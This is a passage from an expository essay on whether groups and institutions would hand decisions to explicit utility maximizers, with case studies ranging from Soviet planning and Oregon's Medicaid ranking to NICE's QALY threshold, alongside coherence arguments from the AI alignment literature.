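|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

Suppose the two members of a group want to fight each other, because each is confident of winning. If the group decides by averaging their utilities and beliefs, it will reject the fight, since it expects a bad result on average. That decision is coherent, but it overrules a preference that both members share.

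In an article written in 1997, Mongin (2017) called such agreement "spurious unanimity" and argued against requiring the group to respect it. That seems right for the duel, where the two men agree only because at least one of them is wrong about his chances. Dietrich shows that a fully rational group is possible if it has to respect unanimity only when its members hold the same beliefs. Such a group takes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it combines their probabilities by raising each to a power that acts as its weight and multiplying the results. Ordinary averaging of probabilities fails because, when the members learn something new, averaging their updated beliefs generally gives a different result from updating the group's earlier average.

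Mathematically, a group whose members hold different beliefs can still be coherent, but the members must accept that it will sometimes refuse to do what they all want. When this happens, each member will think the group has made a mistake. It would be hard to persuade people to hand over control on those terms.

### A machine that settles bets

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered people or states bargaining over a machine that will act for them. He assumed that they want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for another. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, noted that the "agent" acting for the parties could also be a corporation, and that the result bears on treaties and joint ventures.

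Critch proved that such a machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also change the parties' weights as it learns about the world. With two parties, it chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(what it has seen) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(what it has seen) × E₂(U₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights at the start, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two parties gave to what the machine has seen, and E₁(U₁) and E₂(U₂) are the utilities they now expect from the action. A party that predicted the observations well gains weight. If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule becomes Harsanyi's.

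In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each rates no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. The cake will look either red or green. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will look red, while Bob thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan before they see the cake.

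Critch's rule produces the same plan. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, dividing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always divides the cake, and if her weight is higher, she gets all of it whatever the colour. Every policy with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

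This is consistent with Mongin's result. Mongin observed in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the impossibility disappears if the utility of an outcome can depend without restriction on the state of the world. Critch's machine works as if a hidden coin had decided both whose beliefs are true and whose utilities count. It formally maximizes expected utility, but no such coin exists, and neither party holds the machine's goal.

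The weights can change drastically. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and on each of 20 occasions the machine observes something that she thought 60 per cent likely and he thought 50 per cent likely. Her weight is then 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times his, so he has less than 3 per cent of the total. He agreed to this at the start because he expected his predictions to be more accurate than hers. By the end he has strong reason to want the machine switched off, unless he has come to share her goals. Two states could sign such an agreement only if each could trust the other to keep obeying the machine even if the other had lost most of its weight.

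Critch also lists problems his theorem leaves open. It does not determine each party's starting weight, and even a machine that completely ignores one party can be Pareto-optimal. The parties may have reason to exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement, or how much the machine's decisions affect them. He also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from one another, which is unrealistic if one of them has private information.

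### Is profit the obvious answer for a firm?

A firm seems able to avoid conflicts between its owners' goals by aiming for profit. Its owners may disagree about politics and religion, but they all have a use for money. Omohundro's comparison of corporations with AI is based on this view of the firm.

Michael Jensen, a financial economist, made the best-known case for giving firms a single objective in a 2001 article on the purpose of the corporation. He argued that a firm with several objectives has no objective, because no one can maximize several things at once unless they always rise and fall together. Suppose a price cut would reduce profit by 2 million dollars and raise market share by five percentage points. A manager told to maximize both has no way to decide whether to make the cut. If the firm values each point of market share at half a million dollars, the added share is worth 2.5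 million and she should make the cut, but then the firm is maximizing one combined quantity.

Jensen wanted that quantity to be the long-run market value of the whole firm, including its debt as well as its shares. He was attacking stakeholder theory, the view that managers should balance the interests of everyone with a stake in the firm, such as employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. He argued that without a rule for trading off these interests, managers can justify almost anything they do and nobody can hold them to account.

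Robert Phillips, Edward Freeman and Andrew Wicks, three defenders of stakeholder theory, replied in 2003 that a manager told to maximize shareholder value also has to work out what to do each day. She can try to do it in countless ways, and she has to judge how employees and customers will respond. They also thought that a manager who answers to several groups may have less room to serve herself, because more people are watching her.

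Jensen is right that consistent choice requires a rate of exchange between goals, but this does not show that the rate should be the one that maximizes market value. A weighted sum of stakeholders' interests would be just as consistent. The advantage of Jensen's proposal is that markets price the firm, so nobody has to negotiate the weights.

Even shareholders may disagree about whether a firm should maximize its market value. In standard economic theory, they all want it to do so if markets are competitive and people can trade every kind of risk. In practice, some hold shares in rival firms, some need money sooner than others, and some care about how the firm makes its profits. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a company should serve its shareholders' welfare, which may include their wish to avoid pollution. They also argued that shareholders should vote on such matters,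 which would bring back all the difficulties of voting.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition whose members have conflicting goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. The firm sets an acceptable level for each goal instead of maximizing any of them. When two goals conflict, it attends to them one after another. For example, it may produce whatever customers ask for until costs rise too high, then keep production steady until customers complain. Spare money and staff, which they called organizational slack, let the firm satisfy its different members without comparing their demands.

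A firm that behaves like this may build up inventory in spring and pay to get rid of it in autumn, which resembles the collector's circular trades. But it also avoids a fight over how to weigh the sales department's goals against the factory's. If that fight would do more harm than the waste, the firm has a reason to remain incoherent.

### Does competition force firms to maximize?

If firms that fail to maximize profit go bankrupt, perhaps it does not matter how firms make decisions. Armen Alchian proposed a version of this argument in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving later, although none of them planned the journey. In the same way, a market can favour profitable firms even if their managers don't know why they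 are profitable.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that economists may assume firms maximize returns, because a business that doesn't come close to doing so is unlikely to survive for long. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which are arranged as if each leaf had calculated how to get the most sunlight.

Alchian's more cautious version supports a weaker conclusion. He pointed out that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the greatest possible profits, so it only has to do well enough compared with its rivals. If all the runners in a race are slow, one of them still wins. Neither version implies that a surviving firm contains an explicit maximizer, since the leaves contain none.

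In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues reported a field experiment that tested whether firms had already adopted profitable methods. They studied 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant, and a randomly chosen group of plants then received four more months of free help with introducing better practices. The practices were simple, such as recording defects, maintaining machines regularly and keeping track of yarn stocks, and factories in richer countries had used them for decades.

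Productivity in the treatment group's plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received this help had opened more plants. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle had been a lack of information. Some owners had not heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, apparently because better-run rivals could not easily expand, as owners relied on a limited number of family members to fill senior posts.

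Seventeen firms are a small sample, and tariffs protected them from foreign competitors, so selection may be stronger elsewhere. But selection leaves large differences even in the United States, where Chad Syverson found that within a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. States face even less selection pressure, because badly run states rarely disappear.

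The Indian experiment is evidence against the claim that competition forces firms to maximize. It does not support the disagreement explanation, because the owners wanted more profit but did not know how to get it, which is closer to the capability explanation.

### When each member wants a different maximizer

A group can lack a maximizer even though every member would like one. Suppose two states could each build a machine to govern their joint affairs. Each rates control by its own machine at 10, control by the other's at 0, and the present arrangement, with no machine in control, at 4. Each would hand control to its own machine but reject the other's, so they would not agree on either.

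The two states could toss a coin to decide whose machine to use. The winner would get 10 and the loser 0, so each state's expected utility would be 5. This is better than the 4 each gets under the old arrangement, so both should agree to the toss. But once the coin has landed, the loser gets 0 if it keeps the agreement and 4 if it can restore the old arrangement. Unless something forces it to comply, it will break the agreement, and the other state knows this in advance. With three states in the same position, a fair draw would give each an expected utility of only about 3.3, so they would not agree to it.

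A machine that served all the parties could be better than a lottery, but they would first have to agree on how much weight it gives each of them and what it should do when their beliefs conflict. Critch warns that if this bargaining is too difficult, the parties may obtain separate machines that compete, which between states could mean an arms race.

The lack of a shared maximizer is therefore weak evidence about whether the members of a firm or state would object to one that served their own goals. Better evidence comes from what people do with decisions they can hand over without anyone else's consent.

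## What happened when institutions tried to decide by an explicit objective?

A government or public agency can often adopt a formula for its own decisions without getting everyone affected to agree. Five attempts to do this left records good enough to show what the institution wanted to maximize, who could overrule the result and why it changed course. In all five, people kept control of the decisions and used a written objective or formula as a guide, so none put an explicit maximizer in charge.

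### Soviet optimal planning

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming in the late 1930s. It is a method for finding the quantities that maximize a weighted sum when resources are limited. Suppose a clothing factory has 100 hours of machine time and 80 hours of labour. A coat takes 2 hours of machine time and 1 hour of labour, and a shirt takes 1 hour of each. The planners value a coat at 3 points and a shirt at 2, so they need the numbers of coats (c) and shirts (s) that

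maximize 3c + 2s, where 2c + s ≤ 100 and c + s ≤ 80.

The best plan is 20 coats and 60 shirts, worth 180 points. With one more hour of machine time the factory could make 21 coats and 59 shirts, worth 181, so an extra hour is worth 1 point. Economists call this value a shadow price. Kantorovich wanted planners to use shadow prices for the same purpose as market prices, so that a local manager could tell whether a decision would benefit the whole economy. But the best plan depends on the points the planners assign to each product. If they value a coat at 5 points, the best plan is 50 coats and no shirts.

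Soviet planners used mathematical optimization as a tool. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) listed successful applications such as long-term plans for some industries and the location of farm production. He conceded that many applications were isolated, and that nobody had yet found an effective and generally acceptable way to use the method for national planning. The necessary data often contained large errors, or did not exist because nobody had needed them before. It was hard to give managers a personal interest in reporting accurately. An industry that adopted shadow prices would also conflict with neighbouring industries that still used the official ones. Finally, the models described production better than they described what consumers wanted, which made it hard to choose an objective.

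He also met opposition from Marxist economists, who thought his valuations contradicted the labour theory of value. According to *In the service of plenty*, a history of his career, someone destroyed the proofs of one of his articles for an economics journal at least twice. He eventually won official recognition, including the Lenin Prize in 1965, but the theoretical work on optimal growth never left the Academy of Sciences. He thought that a Moscow institute's ambition to programme the whole economy was exaggerated, and after 1971 he worked mainly on smaller problems such as transport.

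In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed something more ambitious, a national computer network with a centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals. He took the plan, later known as OGAS, to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. The New East Digital Archive reports that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier, had promised to support it. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state would still have made economic decisions by plan, using computer models to speed up the work. The Politburo would therefore have kept its power over the economy even if it had funded the whole plan.

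It refused him the money, and the party congress of 1971 endorsed only an expansion of local computer systems. But OGAS did not disappear. *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) calls it the previous decade's most important large-scale effort to improve control of the Soviet economy.

Accounts of the opposition differ in emphasis. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee, which feared losing influence, while other accounts stress the finance minister's wish to protect his ministry. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and officials. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), explains that ministries refused to share information or power, so each built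 its own incompatible system. Local officials kept sending in flattering figures. The number of documents in circulation rose from roughly 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s.

Honest officials and better computers might not have been enough. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how long it would take to calculate an optimal plan. With the best methods he knew of, the number of steps needed to solve a linear programme was at most proportional to

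(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error one will accept. If n and m both grow by a factor of 1,000, the number of steps grows by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion.

The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Even if a computer could plan the quantities of all of them in one second, far faster than the software of 2012 could, the plan would be useless because it would ignore transport, treating a coat in Smolensk the same as a coat in Moscow. Planning for 1,000 locations would involve 12 billion quantities. Computing time grows much faster than the number of quantities, so the calculation would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

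Shalizi considers several ways around this. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the number of steps depends only on the logarithm of the error. Calculating only the prices, and leaving firms to trade at them, is as hard as calculating the plan. Planners could split the economy into separate problems, but these would all compete for the same labour, and separate planners connected by prices look much like a market. Fixed costs make the problem harder, since no general method can efficiently optimize an economy that has them.

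The thousand-year estimate is the weakest part of Shalizi's argument. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as n^2.37. Under his other assumptions, it would cut the thousand years to about five months, but it relies on matrix multiplication methods that are too cumbersome for practical use. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott has argued that central planning is already tractable, but Shalizi disputes this.

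Faster computers would not supply the missing objective. Kantorovich sometimes avoided the problem by fixing the proportions of different goods, such as three nappies for every towel, and maximizing the number of complete sets, but planners then have to choose the proportions. A planned economy also can't aim for profit as a firm can, because the planners set the prices that determine what is profitable. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but the officials who filled in the details would still be setting priorities.

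Shalizi argues that a dictator would not solve this problem either, because no one has real preferences over millions of goods in thousands of places. If he is right, disagreement was only part of the difficulty, since even a country where one person decided everything would have lacked an objective.

### Programme budgeting in Washington

When Robert McNamara became US Secretary of Defense in 1961, the army, navy and air force each prepared their own budget. His comptroller, the economist Charles Hitch, introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which grouped spending by purpose. For example, bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles all belonged to the programme for strategic nuclear forces, so analysts could compare what each contributed relative to its cost.

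Under PPBS, analysts set a measurable objective for a single programme and asked how much more of it an extra dollar would buy. They had no utility function for defence as a whole. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had both worked on these analyses, estimated in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. With 800 warheads, those figures would rise to 39 and 77 per cent. Calculations like this helped McNamara resist requests for more missiles. But he and the president could ignore the analysis, and Congress still decided how much money to provide.

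In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the civilian departments to adopt the Pentagon's budgeting system, PPBS. They had to state their objectives, compare ways of achieving them and project the costs several years ahead. In June 1971, under President Richard Nixon, the budget office stopped requiring departments to submit these analyses and projections. The Pentagon kept a version of PPBS, but Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, returned much of the initiative to the armed services.

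The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was the best-known critic of PPBS. In a 1966 article, he argued that a budget settles whose preferences will prevail. An analyst who looks for the most efficient way to achieve a goal must take the goal as given, and so sides with the people who want it. In 1969 he added a more practical objection, that nobody knew how to do programme budgeting. The Pentagon could draw on analysts who had studied defence for years at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Most civilian departments had few such analysts and produced large amounts of paper that senior officials did not use. Wildavsky wanted to save policy analysis by separating it from PPBS and applying it to selected problems.

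In a 1973 study of the system's demise, Allen Schick found that it had never become part of routine budget preparation. Departments kept negotiating their budgets as before, and the analysts had little influence on the results.

Wildavsky's first objection is a version of the disagreement explanation, and his second is a version of the capability explanation. The capability explanation better accounts for why PPBS survived in the Pentagon but not in the civilian departments, since the armed services also disagreed about their goals. The departments surely also wanted to protect their budgets, but PPBS seldom produced a usable answer for them to reject.

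### Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

Oregon did get a usable answer, but rejected it. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission of eleven people would rank all treatments by priority. The legislature would then decide how far down the list to fund, but could not change the order.

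For its first draft, published in May 1990, the commission used a computer to rank more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by

cost ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts).

A lower result meant a higher priority. The commission measured quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), using a telephone survey of about 1,000 residents. The physician David Hadorn described the results in a 1991 article on cost-effectiveness and the "rule of rescue". Four entries caused particular trouble.

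| Treatment | Improvement | Years | Cost in dollars | Rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | 38.10 | 117.6 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | 4,015 | 117.8 | 372 |
| Splints for a jaw disorder | 0.16 | 5 | 98.51 | 122.2 | 376 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | 0.97 | 48 | 5,744 | 122.5 | 377 |

(The ratings differ slightly from what the other columns give because of rounding.) Ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, and appendicitis can both be fatal, yet surgery for each ranked just below a minor treatment. The public and the commissioners were appalled, and the commission abandoned the draft.

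Hadorn argued that the formula conflicted with the rule of rescue, people's sense that they must save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, whatever the cost. He thought any cost-effectiveness ranking would have this conflict. David Eddy, another physician, replied that the critics were wrong to compare one operation for ectopic pregnancy with one capped tooth. The operation cost as much as capping about 105 teeth, so the formula treated one woman's life as roughly equal to 105 capped teeth. Eddy also thought the commission's data on costs and benefits were too poor to test the method fairly.

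Eddy's comparison is the right one, but many people would still choose to save the woman. They might reject any rule that weighs lives against teeth, or they might think 0.08 for four years exaggerates the value of a capped tooth. If the number is wrong, the commission failed to record what Oregonians wanted, and a better survey might have helped. The episode is therefore good evidence that people will overrule a formula, but weaker evidence that they would overrule one that described their preferences correctly.

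In 1991 the commission started again. It sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as those that prevent death and lead to full recovery, and ranked the categories by its own judgement and the values people had expressed at public meetings. Within each category it ranked treatments mainly by benefit, and cost now mattered little. The commissioners then moved entries by hand wherever the order looked wrong to them. The new list had 709 entries, and the legislature voted to pay for the first 587.

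Oregon also needed approval from the federal government, which refused in August 1992. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, objected that the survey relied partly on what people without disabilities thought of life with a disability, and so might discriminate against disabled patients. Oregon revised its method, the next administration approved the plan in 1993, and the programme began in 1994.

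### A rule for interest rates

In monetary policy, economists agreed more closely about the formula but central bankers would not commit themselves to it. The economist John Taylor proposed the best-known rule in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 0.5 × y,

where π is inflation over the past year and y is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. The first 2 is an estimate of the normal interest rate after inflation, and the second is the target for inflation. If inflation is 3 per cent and output is 1 per cent below its sustainable level, the rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5 per cent.

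Taylor's rule is a fixed response and does not optimize anything. Its underlying objective is to keep inflation near its target and output near its sustainable level, and economists can derive similar rules by minimizing a weighted sum of the squared deviations from both. The interest rate it gives depends heavily on the assumptions. If the normal rate after inflation is 0.5 per cent instead of 2, the rate for the same economy falls from 5 per cent to 3.5. With twice the weight on output, it is 4.5 per cent. In a deep recession, with inflation at 1 per cent and output 7 per cent too low, Taylor's original rule gives −1 per cent, and a central bank cannot easily set a rate below zero.

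The US Federal Reserve calculates the results of several such rules before it decides, but its policy committee can choose another rate. Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to give the rules legal weight with a bill introduced in 2014. The House passed later versions in 2015 and, as part of a larger bill on financial regulation, in 2017, but none became law. The Federal Reserve would have had to report, within 48 hours of a policy meeting, which rule it was following and how that rule differed from Taylor's. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have checked the report. The Federal Reserve could still have departed from its rule if it explained why.

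Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 2014 that committing to a mathematical rule would be a "grave mistake". In a 2015 letter to congressional leaders, she objected that a simple rule leaves out most of what policymakers know about the economy and would have kept interest rates too high after the financial crisis. She also argued that audits of individual decisions would expose the committee to short-term political pressure. Taylor supported the legislation and pointed out that the Federal Reserve could choose its own rule and change it later. He argued that its departure from such rules in 2003–2005 had helped cause the housing boom.

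Yellen's first objection is about capability, and a rule that used more information might meet it. Her concern about political pressure would apply even to a perfect rule, because it is about who can hold the committee to account. Both objections also served the Federal Reserve's interest in its own independence, so it is hard to know how much the technical one mattered. Since July 2017 the Federal Reserve has published comparisons with several rules in its regular reports to Congress, so it was evidently willing to show the calculations as long as they did not restrict its decisions.

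### What England pays for a year of good health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has used a formula for much longer. Set up in 1999, it advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to pay for, and the NHS must normally fund the medicines it recommends. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. For a new treatment, NICE calculates

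extra cost ÷ extra QALYs,

compared with the treatment patients already receive. If a new drug costs £18,000 more per patient and provides 0.6 more QALYs, it costs £30,000 per QALY. For most of its history NICE normally accepted treatments below £20,000 per QALY and required increasingly strong reasons between £20,000 and £30,000.

An independent committee makes each recommendation after hearing from patients, doctors and the manufacturer, and it may depart from the formula. A 2015 article by Helen Dakin and colleagues found that cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the committees' past decisions. A treatment had an even chance of rejection at about £40,000 per QALY. The committees therefore mostly followed the formula, but with an effective threshold well above the official range.

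NICE has also changed the formula when its results seemed unacceptable. In 2009 it began to allow higher costs for drugs that extend the lives of dying patients. In 2022 it replaced this exception with extra weight for severe conditions. If the drug in the example treats a condition that qualifies for a weight of 1.2, its 0.6 QALYs count as 0.72 and its cost falls to £25,000 per QALY. This resembles Oregon's response to the rule of rescue, except that NICE wrote the public's objection into the formula. Ministers have also bypassed NICE. From 2011 the government ran a separate fund for cancer drugs, which paid for many that NICE had rejected.

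The threshold has never had a firm basis in evidence. In a 2015 report for the NHS's research funder, Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the NHS gained one QALY for roughly every £13,000 it spent on existing services. If so, spending £30,000 on a new drug to gain one QALY deprives other patients of about 2.3 QALYs. An institution trying to maximize the nation's health would have lowered the threshold.

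On 1 December 2025, the British government announced a trade agreement with the United States that would instead raise NICE's standard threshold range to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. In return, the United States agreed to exempt British medicines from tariffs. NICE expected the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines each year. The government also proposed giving ministers formal power to direct NICE on the threshold. The new range came from negotiations over drug prices and tariffs, without a new estimate of what the NHS could achieve by spending the money elsewhere.

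NICE's formula has lasted even though NICE regularly uses it to refuse treatments that patients want. One likely reason is that the committees can make exceptions and ministers can change the threshold, so nobody has to abolish the formula to escape a particular result. It also helps that NICE judges one treatment at a time, whereas Oregon published its whole ranking at once, so anyone could look through it for absurd comparisons.

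### Machines that act without approval

Trading programs and social media feeds have considerable freedom to act without anyone approving each decision, but only within a narrow field, and their owners have not handed over control. Trading programs buy and sell shares too quickly for a person to check every order, so other safeguards apply. US rules require brokers to screen orders automatically against limits on size and credit, and exchanges pause trading when the market falls by 7 per cent in a day. European rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once. These measures do not always work in time. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Social media feeds come closer to explicit maximization. Code that Twitter published in 2023 scored each post much as one calculates an expected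 utility, multiplying the probability of each user reaction by a weight and adding the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report for abuse −369. Engineers choose such weights and can change them or shut the system down, and European law requires the largest platforms to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them.

### The evidence from each case

The five cases are unusually well documented, so they are not a representative sample of institutions. An institution that quietly followed a formula for years, or never considered one, would have left less to study. In the table, evidence of unwillingness supports the preference explanation, and evidence of inability supports the capability explanation. Question marks indicate uncertain entries.

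| Case | Unwillingness | Inability | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet optimal planning | Some: ministries would not share information or power. Top leaders' own wishes (?) | Strong: false data, too much computation, no usable objective | Some: ministries competed, and Marxist economists opposed the method |
| PPBS | Some: departments protected their budgets (?) | Strong outside the Pentagon: few analysts, no clear measures | Some: budgets settle conflicts over goals, as Wildavsky argued |
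| Oregon's list | Strong: commissioners rejected the ranking when they saw it. Would they have rejected an accurate one (?) | Some: poor data, and perhaps a formula that misdescribed people's values (?) | Some: federal officials objected on behalf of disabled people |
| Taylor rule | Strong: the Federal Reserve refused to give a rule legal weight | Some: a simple rule omits information, and sustainable output is hard to estimate | Strong: Congress, the Federal Reserve and economists disagreed about the need for a rule and its form |
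| NICE's threshold | Some: committees and ministers kept the power to make exceptions | Weak: the formula works, but the right threshold is unknown (?) | Some: patients, drug companies and ministers want different thresholds (?) |

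## Does an incoherent agent have reason to build a maximizer?

The institutions that adopted written objectives kept the power to overrule them. Keeping that power may have been a mistake by their own standards. If Omohundro is right, an agent whose incoherence causes it losses has a reason to become coherent. But an agent can often reduce those losses without handing over control, and a maximizer brings its own risks.

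### How losses could make agents more coherent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways in which losses could make agents more coherent:

1. An agent that notices its losses has an incentive to reform its own preferences.
2. The people who design an agent, or a selection process that rewards success, may favour more coherent versions of it.
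3. Coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

Grace was replying to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who, like Armstrong and colleagues, had pointed out that any behaviour fits some utility function. She answers that an agent's coherence depends on what it wants as well as what it does. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one of them happy to sit and talk. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay parked, but only the second couple has a reason to change something.

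Her main example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay 5 dollars a week, then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these goals differently in each comparison, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, even though an outside observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. This waste gives it a reason to make the weights consistent.

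Grace expects such reforms to leave an agent's goals mostly unchanged. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on a figure like 12, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated new goal. But it will waste less, and so pursue its goals more effectively.

She concedes that nobody knows how strong these forces are. They evidently haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. But she warns against inferring too much from this, since computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution that long. The strength of the forces also depends on how easily an agent can change itself. Other forces may have pushed humans toward incoherence, because social animals can benefit from hypocrisy.

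Grace also doubts whether a truly incoherent agent should want to reform, although she thinks such agents often do. The collector with circular preferences, for example, has lost 3 dollars and gained nothing after three swaps, but she thought each swap was worth more than the dollar it cost. She can object to the whole sequence only by giving up one of the preferences that made her agree to it, and she has no other preference on which to base that choice.

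### Do only maximizers avoid such losses?

Even strong pressure towards coherence would produce utility maximizers only if agents that don't maximize utility could not avoid the losses incoherence can cause. Many writers on AI believed a theorem proved that they could not. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists.

The theorem people usually have in mind is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It states that one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

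- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence.* Mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which of them it prefers. The usual answers to Allais's choices violate this.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B to the gamble when that chance is low enough.

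The theorem does not show that an agent will lose anything by violating its conditions. Showing that requires a separate money-pump argument, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. Suppose a retired teacher can't choose between a cottage by the sea and a flat near her grandchildren. If she were indifferent, adding a garden shed to the cottage would settle the matter. But although she likes the cottage better with the shed, she has no preference between either version and the flat. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the flat would need the same utility as both versions of the cottage, and the two versions need different utilities.

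She seems open to exploitation. If she can have the cottage with the shed, she might give it up for the flat, and then give up the flat for the cottage without the shed. She would end up with something worse than she could have had at the start. Thornley answers that she can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the cottage with the shed, she would refuse the cottage without it and keep the flat.

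This policy never makes her choose against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can work out what she would do later. Suppose she gives up X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could make her choose against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z but the policy ruled out Y for being worse than X. Because her preferences are transitive, Z would then also be worse than X. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than X and would not have given X up.

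Gustafsson, the philosopher who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), objects that the teacher has no reason to follow the policy at the second choice. The cottage with the shed is no longer available, and the one without it is no worse than the flat. In his view, what she could have chosen earlier should not matter to her now. He also points out that wanting to avoid money pumps is not enough to justify the policy, because she could avoid them equally well by completing her preferences.

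Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but to predict what agents will become, we only need to know whether an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself from exploitation. It can, if it remembers what it has turned down and sticks to the policy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions rely on completeness, so this affects those arguments too.

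### Would an agent with gaps want to fill them?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, made a different reply, that agents with incomplete preferences would do better by completing them. Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Their utilities for three toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
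| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose that on half of all evenings they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, John averages 1.5 and David 2. If both agree in advance to give them up, John averages 2 and David 2.5, because they eat anchovy as often as before but pepperoni replaces mushroom. If they started with anchovy on three evenings out of four, David would lose by this deal, but both would gain if John still gave up his veto entirely and David gave up his only a third of the time, chosen at random. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents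 with preference gaps like this have an incentive to sign such contracts, or modify themselves, until they behave as a single maximizer.

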